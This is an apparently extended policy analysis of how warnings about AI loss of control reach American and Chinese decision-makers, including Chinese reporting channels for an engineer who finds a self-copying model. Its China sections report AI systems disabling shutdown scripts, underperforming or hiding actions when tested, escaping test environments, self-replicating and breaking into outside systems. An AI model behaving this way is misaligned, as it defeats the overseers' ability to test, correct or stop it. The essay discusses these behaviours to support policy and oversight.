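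In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, from the law firm WilmerHale, found that candidates had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The election may therefore help bills on loss of control of AI to pass, even though voters mostly heard about other problems.

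### What the warnings caused

News outlets reported on AI agents breaking into outside systems throughout these months, so a decision that followed an employee's warning may have been a response to the break-ins. The table gives the evidence for five of the later events.

| Event | Link to an employee's warning | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators' statement, 3 September | Used the July letter's phrase "pace the frontier" | Cited AI agents' hacking and did not mention the letter |
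| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Linked to the July letter, and came four days after Coxon resigned | Gave faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in as its reasons |
| Altman's promise of access for evaluators, 12 September | Indirect, through Amodei's essay | OpenAI had already worked with METR on the break-in |
| White House accord, 29 September | Timing only | Break-ins, company leaders' requests, the coming election |
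| Coxon's testimony, 5 October | Direct, because Coxon was the witness | Break-ins may have made the council more interested |

Coxon probably affected the timing of the leaders' calls more than their content. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and Amodei had signed the July letter. In August, OpenAI had said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon, but credited the resignation with bringing the debate to public attention. The public outcry peaked seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which suggests that the break-in alone was not enough to cause it.

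The clearest change in company practice is the use of embedded evaluators. Amodei and Altman promised them in September, and both companies had arrangements in place by November. Altman made his promise within hours of Amodei's essay and said he agreed with it, so Amodei evidently influenced him. The public record does not show that either man would have refused evaluators if Coxon had stayed in his job.

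### Does public alarm reward exaggeration?

The attention a warning receives is a poor guide to its quality. Coxon's posts about gambling with people's lives spread much further than most technical findings do, and his admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety was less likely to make a headline. Employees who notice this may learn to describe dangers in the most frightening terms. If a disaster then does not happen when predicted, the public may disbelieve the next warning, even if it is better supported.

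The July letter shows that a public warning can also be too cautious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger that AI could destroy civilisation. thezvi replied that blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Several signatories defended the letter's modest request on its merits. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also wanted to be sure the option existed.

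### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their calls were an election-season manipulation or "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

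Established companies could gain from costly rules, because they can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new competitor cannot. Employees often own shares in these companies, so their signatures do not remove the suspicion that the warnings serve the companies' interests. Willison noted that Anthropic has denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei could also point to the evaluators that Anthropic accepted before any law required them.

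Sacks's dare cannot settle whether a company is sincere. If the signatories are right about competition, even a sincere company would refuse to slow down alone, since it would lose ground to its rivals. Slowing down together is legally difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support. But a company with a clear lead could give up part of it without falling behind, so competition does not justify a leader's refusal to make any sacrifice.

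The details of a law are better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives. The revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws exempt most new companies from the strictest requirements. A federal law that imposed the same compliance costs on a ten-person company as on a large one would support Sacks's suspicion much more strongly.

### Could warnings divide the parties?

If voters come to associate AI safety with one party, the other party may oppose rules its members would once have supported. Sacks's remark about the election shows how easily this could happen, and a Democratic Congress investigating AI companies under a Republican president may make it more likely.

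So far the disagreement has not followed party lines closely. Republicans sponsored two of the three prominent bills in September, and members of both parties predicted that all three would stall. The July letter named no party and presented its request as continuing the government's existing work on monitoring new models. thezvi interpreted that wording as an appeal to the White House, whose support the signatories needed.

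## How scientists reach China's leaders

China has no competitive elections or independent legislature through which public alarm could force a decision, so scientists who want its leaders to act on an AI danger have to persuade officials directly. They have one advantage over American scientists. According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), technology executives often dominate debates on AI policy in the United States, while in China academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them when developing policy.

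Officials publish little of this advice, so outsiders can seldom document its influence and more often have to infer it from timing, similar wording or personal connections.

| Route | Who controls access | Who receives the advice | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session | Party offices propose the topic and speaker, and top leaders approve | The Politburo's 24 members | The speaker's name and an official summary |
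| Academy advice | The two national academies and their members | Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet | Some reports |
| Internal reference report | Editors at news agencies, universities and research institutes | Officials above a set rank, sometimes top leaders | Usually nothing |
| Ministry think tank | The ministry that supervises it | That ministry and other officials | Many reports |
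| Expert committee | The ministry or organisation that appoints it | The same ministry or organisation | Published guidelines and reports, but not the discussions |

### Lectures to the Politburo

In a Politburo study session, an invited expert lectures China's top party leaders, and the general secretary, Xi Jinping, then speaks on the subject. Chinese press accounts of earlier sessions describe months of preparation. The party's General Office and its Central Policy Research Office propose topics for the leaders to approve. A ministry or university recommends a speaker, who drafts a text, revises it with officials and rehearses it. Anyone who wanted to add a warning about loss of control would need the officials checking the text to accept it. Afterwards the state news agency, Xinhua, publishes a summary, mostly of Xi's remarks. In its summaries of the AI sessions, Xinhua named the speakers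 but did not report who chose them.

Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, gave the Politburo its first lecture on AI in 2018. At that session, the leaders called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks when leaders used such phrases in those years, they mainly meant national security and China's control over its own technology. Gao's paper on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI did not appear until 2021, so the lecture is not evidence that he warned the Politburo about them.

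Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, spoke at the next session on AI, on 25 April 2025. Zheng, a computer vision expert, has rarely discussed large AI models in public, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. He had been a delegate to three party congresses. At the session, Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Concordia AI considered this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document up to then.

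*Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, collects short commentaries by specialists who disagreed about what the session meant. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's remarks his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the summary did not mention large language models, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and saw the choice of Zheng as a further sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in them. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered the risks of the most advanced models.

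According to the public record, Zheng had the Politburo's attention and Xi spoke about risk at the same meeting, but nothing in the record shows that Zheng changed Xi's mind. As Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted in the same collection, Xi also uses study sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy, so he may use a session to announce a view that the leaders already hold.

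In January 2026, Xi warned about loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS says in a later collection, DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that he was speaking about new technologies in general.

### Letters and internal reports

China's two national academies, one for sciences and one for engineering, submit advisory reports and members' proposals to the party leadership and the State Council. Their best-known success came before modern AI, in March 1986, when four members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, urging the country to keep up with foreign advances in high technology. Two days later Deng wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision, and the government set up a large research programme, named 863 after the year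 and month of the letter. The dated letter, Deng's note and the programme that followed document the scientists' influence.

The public evidence on AI safety is much thinner. In 2024 the government published a letter from Xi praising the scientific work of Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The letter's official title describes it as a reply, so Yao had evidently written to Xi first and can get a letter to him. It is unclear from Xi's praise whether Yao has warned him about AI.

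An internal reference report, or *neican*, is a restricted-circulation report written for Chinese officials and not for the public. It typically reaches a leader in four steps:

1. A scholar, journalist or researcher writes a short memo on a problem and what to do about it.
2. Editors at a news agency, university or research institute decide whether to issue it, often shorten it, and choose a series that only officials of a certain rank receive.
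3. The leader's staff decide whether to put it on the leader's desk.
4. The leader may write an instruction in the margin, which can oblige a ministry to investigate or act.

Authors can be franker in an internal report than in a newspaper because the report does not embarrass the government in public. But many universities reward staff whose reports earn a leader's written comment, which gives scholars a reason to choose subjects and conclusions that leaders will like. Secrecy also makes this route almost impossible for outsiders to assess. If a memo on self-copying models led Xi to order an inquiry, the public might see only a new phrase in a speech months later.

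The General Office manages much of the paperwork that reaches the top leaders and helps organise the study sessions. A scientist who sends the same warning by letter, internal report and academy proposal may therefore depend on the same few officials each time.

### Think tanks and expert committees

Several ministries have their own think tanks. In March 2025, researchers at one supervised by the science ministry warned in an article that people could use AI to design toxins or optimise the spread of a pathogen. One of the researchers had already worked with policymakers, helping to draft China's 2017 national AI plan and several five-year plans. The newsletter that reported the article did not identify any decision that followed.

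A think tank can also advise the government to prioritise other risks over loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, helps to write national AI standards and tests Chinese models. In a November 2025 report, summarised in *AI Safety in China*, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. CAICT gave data leaks by chatbots medium priority because they were likely but not very severe. It gave loss of control of AGI medium-to-low priority because it considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

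CAICT did not dismiss loss of control in its ranking, which came eight months before the Hugging Face break-in. But its method may give too little weight to rare catastrophes. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, while a 50% chance of 100 deaths amounts to 50. A ranking that marks dangers down for being unlikely or immature could still place the first danger below the second.

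Expert committees can put an idea into an official document more directly. In September 2021 the science ministry's committee on AI governance issued ethical norms, including one to keep AI "always under human control". Its chair was Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua who also advises the State Council. The committee's influence on this text is documented because it issued the text itself. However, the norms were not binding and came from a single ministry.

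The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, organises the annual World Internet Conference, which has an expert committee on AI. In November 2025 the committee's safety programme published a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel. The experts proposed international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the use of a model. Official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, so the experts' concerns apparently did not reach the leaders' speeches.

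Legal scholars advise the government too. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued in an academic journal that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development or use of AI technologies that threaten human survival. He called for strict conditions to prevent abuse of that power. He acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars did not even agree on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

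### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao, Xue and Zeng also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association with Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads a security research centre at Tsinghua. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the association's origins from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media and party documents.

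The founders brought different kinds of access. Yao had scientific prestige and told a Shanghai conference in 2024, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Xue knew how the government makes technology policy. Fu had diplomatic experience and led work on a set of AI principles in 2019. Zeng had briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks and signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

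The idea for the association grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese counterpart, and several Chinese participants responded enthusiastically. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month, and in September showed a slide at the United Nations naming another network with a similar role. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and several websites were presented as the institute's.

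The founders launched the association in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It brought existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, into one network, so the government did not have to choose among them. This also brought some disagreement into the association, because CAICT gave medium-to-low priority to the danger that most worries several of the founders.

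At home, the association can advise the government and give its experts more standing when they speak to officials. Some member organisations already test models for dangerous abilities. But in June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association itself tested models or had its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute, by comparison, began with a budget of £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. The association had no visible power to make a Chinese developer hand over a model or delay its release.

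The founders aimed much of their work at foreigners. The website was in English only, and the association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses them. Fu wrote that the association had government support, but neither she nor the website identified the department that gave it. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government had backed the association mainly to gain a part in international discussions. They also thought that Xi's remarks to the Politburo two months after the launch suggested that the group might be influencing the leadership. They inferred this from the timing and subject of the remarks, and had no record of anyone advising Xi.

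### From a technical paper to a party journal

In 2021 Gao, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and five other researchers published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They described an "intelligence explosion", in which a system repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. They wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic."

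The researchers named three sources of danger: people cannot interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a system's "consciousness" may become uncontrollable. Their solutions were much less clear. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that they used "consciousness" to mean both a human-like ability to learn, which they wanted to develop, and a quality that might help a system escape control. They also called evolutionary algorithms (which improve solutions by repeated variation and selection) a feasible way to give AI human values, then wrote that this would be extremely difficult. A minister could learn from the researchers' paper that some eminent scientists were worried, but not what to order a company to do.

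No public record shows that the paper changed a government decision. Sheehan considered the paper significant because Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies. Gao did not later press for urgent action. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued for urgently shifting research towards safety.

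Later that month, the party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. The sentence appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, biological hazards and cybersecurity. The document covers AI-generated content elsewhere, which is good evidence that this sentence concerned something other than censorship, but weaker evidence that it concerned loss of control. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, although an official from Jiangsu province wrote in the party newspaper *People's Daily* about keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Any influence by scientists is inferred, and the speeches in Shanghai that July probably came too late to affect the document, because writing one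 takes months.

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI was advancing so fast that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The English wording comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection of statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arcesati called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She also noted that Xi distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, a hint that he might be worried about flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, but Xi now gave it a prominent place.

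The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, can mean more than an AI system escaping its makers. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant neural networks that people could not reliably direct, and his most immediate worries included fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Xi may therefore have meant something broader than Yao does.

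The plainest warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal. An author using the name Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers took the term for "explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. *Qiushi*'s website published the passage again on 27 November, so its editors evidently did not regard it as a mistake.

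The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay about global governance. Much of the rest covers deepfakes, criminals' attacks on water and power systems, military AI, American export controls and poor countries' lack of computing power. The author called for firm safety limits and human control of AI, but did not propose slowing development. Because rival countries distrust each other, the author suggested they first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

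The essay names no scientist and cites Xi's July speech as its guide, so Xi's influence on the author is documented, but any influence by Gao, Yao or Zeng is inferred. The essay's warning about human survival goes further than the July remarks that MIRI quoted. It resembles what Yao and Zeng had said for years, but the author could also have learned of the danger from foreign news.

### What shared wording can prove

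Some phrases appeared in experts' documents before China's leaders used them.

| Idea | Earlier expert document | Later use by leaders |
|---|---|---|
| AI "always under human control" | Science ministry committee, September 2021 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023, and his speech of July 2026 |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | The same committee document, in similar terms | Politburo session, April 2025, and Xi's speech of July 2026 |
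| "Global public good" | Report on AI safety by several Chinese institutions, July 2024 | Politburo session, April 2025 |

Xue is connected with every row, as chair of the committee and lead drafter of the 2024 report. This makes him a plausible link between scientists and leaders, but that link is an inference. Officials who write party documents often reuse approved phrases, so once Xi had used one, its later appearances are weak evidence of who was advising him. The Politburo's wording could also have come from the national emergency plan, where the government had put similar emergency mechanisms in February 2025.

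A phrase can also change meaning as it passes from experts to leaders. The 2024 report called on governments to fund and share the results of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, as public goods. In April 2025 Xi said that AI itself could be a global public good, and stressed helping poorer countries build up their AI. The experts' phrase may have reached Xi without their request for safety funding.

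### Concern, standing or control?

Foreign analysts disagree about why China's leaders now talk about these dangers. The leaders may be sincerely worried, they may want international standing, or they may use "safety" mostly to mean political control. These motives can coexist, and evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help distinguish between them. For example, if worried leaders and leaders who only wanted international standing would each have signed the Bletchley Declaration 90% of the time, China's signature is not evidence for one motive over the other.

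Officials' statements to their own side are better evidence of sincerity than their statements to foreigners, and both the Third Plenum's decision and the *Qiushi* essay were addressed mainly to Chinese officials. Logogram makes a similar argument about scientists, noting that many of their warnings appeared in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or at events with only Chinese audiences, which would be a very inefficient way to mislead foreigners. The leaders' language has also become more specific. In 2024 they called generally for oversight, and two years later they referred to loss of control. Lu's explanation is that Chinese leaders treated AI safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as the models caught up.

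There is also strong evidence that China wants international standing. Sheehan reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making. All the official statements in MIRI's collection were made to foreigners or at international events, although a group looking for signs of willingness to cooperate would be likely to find many there. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance. The *Qiushi* essay, which praises the new organisation, appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen.

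An article on the website of Fu's research centre, Tsinghua CISS, treats talk of risk as part of this contest. It argues that American warnings about "existential risks" make Silicon Valley companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, and it describes China's slogan about AI safety as a challenge to Western dominance. The article shows that people close to the association's founders discuss safety in strategic terms, though it does not prove that Fu shares this view.

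Much official practice supports the political-control reading. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere. China's early AI rules mostly concerned content security, or keeping forbidden material out of AI output. CAICT itself observed that Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks. The day before Xi's July speech, another essay in the party's theory journal described human control as preserving people's judgement and power, a much broader concern than whether a model obeys its developer.

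China's reaction to American warnings in September 2026 was mixed. After three Anthropic researchers said that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, the party-run *Global Times* reported their fears to Chinese readers (translated in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) noted that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. But Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) reported that China officially rejected the week's warnings as "fearmongering". The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that Sunday that did not mention human extinction. His main worry was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, followed by cyber threats.

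Two months later, *Qiushi* printed a warning about human survival. The leadership may have changed its view in between, or different parts of the government may disagree. Officials may also have objected less to the idea than to hearing it from American companies that want to limit Chinese competition.

The political-control reading explains the security ministry's priorities well, but it does not easily explain why the Third Plenum treated content separately or why *Qiushi* described AI developing its own goals. The wish for standing explains much of the association's design. Both explanations are compatible with sincere concern, and the texts written for Chinese officials make it hard to believe that all the talk of loss of control is a performance for foreigners. It is less clear how much the leaders would give up to prevent it. Chinese policy advisers often repeat the party maxim that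 failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and in July Xi restated China's commitment to open-source AI, although developers cannot recall an open-source model once they have released it. If China delayed a leading model because it had failed a loss-of-control test, that would be stronger evidence of concern than another speech, because the leaders would be giving up something they want.

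### Who can use these routes

Suppose the engineer who discovered the self-copying model works for a developer in Shanghai. The engineer cannot ask to lecture the Politburo, join a ministry's committee or choose who reads an internal report. Those routes are open to a few people whom officials already trust, and the engineer's best hope may be to reach one of them through a former professor.

Such a person relies on reputation and political judgement for protection, not on a legal right to speak. According to Logogram, Chinese intellectuals can comment quite freely on their own fields where the leadership has not settled its view, but prudent ones avoid contradicting party policy. Xi's July speech probably made it safer to warn about loss of control, because a scientist can now quote him. It may also have made it riskier to argue against releasing powerful open-source models, because he endorsed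 open source too.

Leaders know Yao's and Gao's records, so they have reason to believe them about the general danger. A specific finding is harder to judge. An academy member who has not seen the company's logs can only vouch for the engineer, and would be risking their own reputation on someone else's test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could try to repeat the test, but only if the company or a regulator gave them the model.

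Xi, at the end of this route, has more power than any receiver described in the earlier sections. If he believed the warning, he could have every relevant ministry act on it without waiting for a court or a vote. He could also ignore it without giving a reason, and the engineer would probably never find out whether he had read it.

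## What Chinese regulators, companies and employees can report

The engineer in Shanghai is unlikely to reach Xi Jinping, but their employer regularly deals with lower-ranking officials. A Chinese developer files its models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), helps write technical standards, reports security incidents and can volunteer its models for state-backed tests. Unlike a letter to a leader, these routes have written procedures. Officials designed most of them to control content or protect computer networks, and have added loss of control over AI to only some.

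| Route | Who reports to whom | Main subjects | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Developer to provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC | Forbidden content, discrimination, personal data, copyright | Not among the tested risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody has a legal duty, because it is guidance | Technical flaws, misuse, social effects | Prominent |
| Emergency-response guide | Company to regulators | Forbidden content, data leaks, cyberattacks | Absent |
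| Cybersecurity incident rules | Network operator to provincial cyberspace office, or to its own regulator and the police | Damage to networks, data and services | Only if it causes such damage |
| Industry ministry think tank's benchmark | Companies volunteer models for testing | Content, jailbreaks, agents, frontier risks | Included since February 2026, but not yet fully tested |

### Registering a model

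A company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It files with its provincial cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the process. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler procedure at the local office. The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) lists 1,245 services and 955 such apps registered by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 services at the end of 2025, so officials have since registered about 50 more a month.

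The national standard used for registration is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It lists 31 risks and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all of them. Developers must also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

The list comes from a 2024 document that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* includes examples such as biased algorithms, leaked personal data, copyright infringement and the correct handling of questions about China's political system and history. The model that worries the engineer could get a perfect score and still copy itself to an outside server, because the test covers what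 a model writes, not what it does with access to a computer.

The engineer also found the problem in an internal trial, and registration covers only services offered to the public. In a *Science* article summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts say the exemption for research and open-source releases is deliberate and meant to encourage innovation. But they also suggest more caution with frontier models and urge developers to be more open about their safety measures.

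Registration gives companies obligations but also some influence over the rules. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside universities and a police ministry research institute. An engineer who cannot get a manager's attention might persuade a colleague who attends the drafting meetings, though changing the wording would take months. CSET's translators doubted that officials could enforce the standard's stricter parts when Chinese companies were competing so fiercely and updating their models so quickly.

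### The framework that describes the engineer's finding

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the third version of its general guidance at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The CAC supervised the drafting. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much closer to the engineer's finding than the registration standard is. A box on unplanned autonomous behaviour lists models that:

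- disabled or rewrote the script meant to shut them down
- deliberately performed worse, or hid their actions, once they noticed a test
- broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no model. It also describes agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It writes in the preface that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and warns that people could lose control over the speed and direction of progress.

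The engineer could attach that box to a complaint, making it harder for a manager to dismiss the finding as an American worry. But the framework does not oblige the manager to do anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and even regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats these annual updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new laws.

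In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk, The Straits Times reported. They also proposed "exploring" a system for sharing security information and early warnings about the software and services that agents depend on, according to Xinhua (2026). This proposal sets a goal for officials but does not give engineers anywhere to send a warning.

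### Emergencies and four-hour deadlines

TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies tells companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. It divides incidents into content security, data security and cyberattacks, and ranks them on four levels. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is on the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is on the second. The guide treats a chatbot explaining hacking techniques as a content problem. Concordia AI found only brief references in the guide to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control. The engineer's company could perhaps report the self-copying as a data leak, since the model's files left its servers, but officials would then look for a person who stole them.

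A separate set of CAC rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, sets the deadlines. An ordinary network operator has four hours to tell its provincial cyberspace office about any incident above the lowest of four severity levels, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their regulator and the police. Operators must send a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident. By comparison, New York will allow AI developers 72 hours to report incidents, and California allows 15 days.

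However, the Chinese reporting deadline applies only after an incident has caused a certain amount of damage, so four self-copying sessions inside the company would probably not count. The rules are also written for operators whose own networks suffer an incident, so if a developer's agents broke into another company, the developer might argue that the victim should report it. Nobody can explain an AI agent's behaviour in four hours, so the first report will contain little beyond the fact that something happened.

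Reporting quickly to the wrong recipient can also bring punishment. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used free software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. This was normal practice and let the maintainers start on a repair. Chinese media reported the next month that the industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the ministry within two days, and restrict sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system therefore has to consider whom to tell first, even when everyone involved wants it fixed.

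### Testing by a state think tank

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark on 10 February 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the first version tested content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The second adds tests for particular industries, agents and frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

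CAICT has so far tested much less than it has listed. *AI Safety in China* reported that during 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucinations (confident false statements) and coding models, and that most of the coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on devices such as phones. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list.

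Companies register to take part, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* noted, so a company that suspects its model will fail can choose not to. CAICT usually publishes results without naming the companies. This probably encourages them to volunteer, but it means customers and other officials cannot tell which model failed. CAICT knows, and could inform the ministry privately.

Other Chinese researchers have already tested the behaviour that worries the engineer. The Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 models into situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden overload or a cut in computing resources. More than half tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to Concordia AI. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety since March 2026, and one of the group's vice-chairs comes from CAICT. These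 people could understand the engineer's logs and write a rule about them, but they have no evident power to postpone a particular release.

### What an employee could do

The engineer in Shanghai would normally start with a manager or the company's safety staff, as in California. Employees of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax may have another option, because both developers listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Under the stock exchange's governance code, listed companies must either let staff raise concerns confidentially and anonymously with a committee made up mostly of independent directors, or explain why they don't. The code covers "possible improprieties in any matter", which is broad enough to include a misleading safety claim, though a lawful release of a dangerous model might not count as improper.

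Outside the company, the engineer could call 12387, the hotline for cybersecurity incidents. The CAC encourages individuals as well as operators to report serious ones. Another of its hotlines, 12377, takes complaints about illegal and harmful material online, so it is better suited to reports of a chatbot producing forbidden content than to reports of one copying itself. The Cybersecurity Law gives anyone the right to report conduct that endangers networks and requires officials to keep that person's details confidential.

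China also pays for some reports. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to set up systems for "whistleblowers", with large rewards and strict protection for insiders who reveal serious violations or major hidden dangers. The market regulator's scheme, which covers fields such as food, medicines and hazardous equipment, pays up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting workplace safety problems. It clearly protects a factory worker who reports a blocked fire exit, but the engineer would have to convince a labour tribunal or a court that a self-copying model is a workplace hazard. To get a reward, the engineer would normally also need proof that the company had broken a rule.

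Petitioning is slower. Anyone may send a complaint to a government petition office, which passes it to the responsible body. That body has 15 days to say whether it will accept the complaint and usually 60 days to decide on it, but the company plans to release its model in three weeks. The complaint may also reach local officials who want the company to succeed. Wuhan's hospitals faced a similar conflict when they left reporting to the city's health officials.

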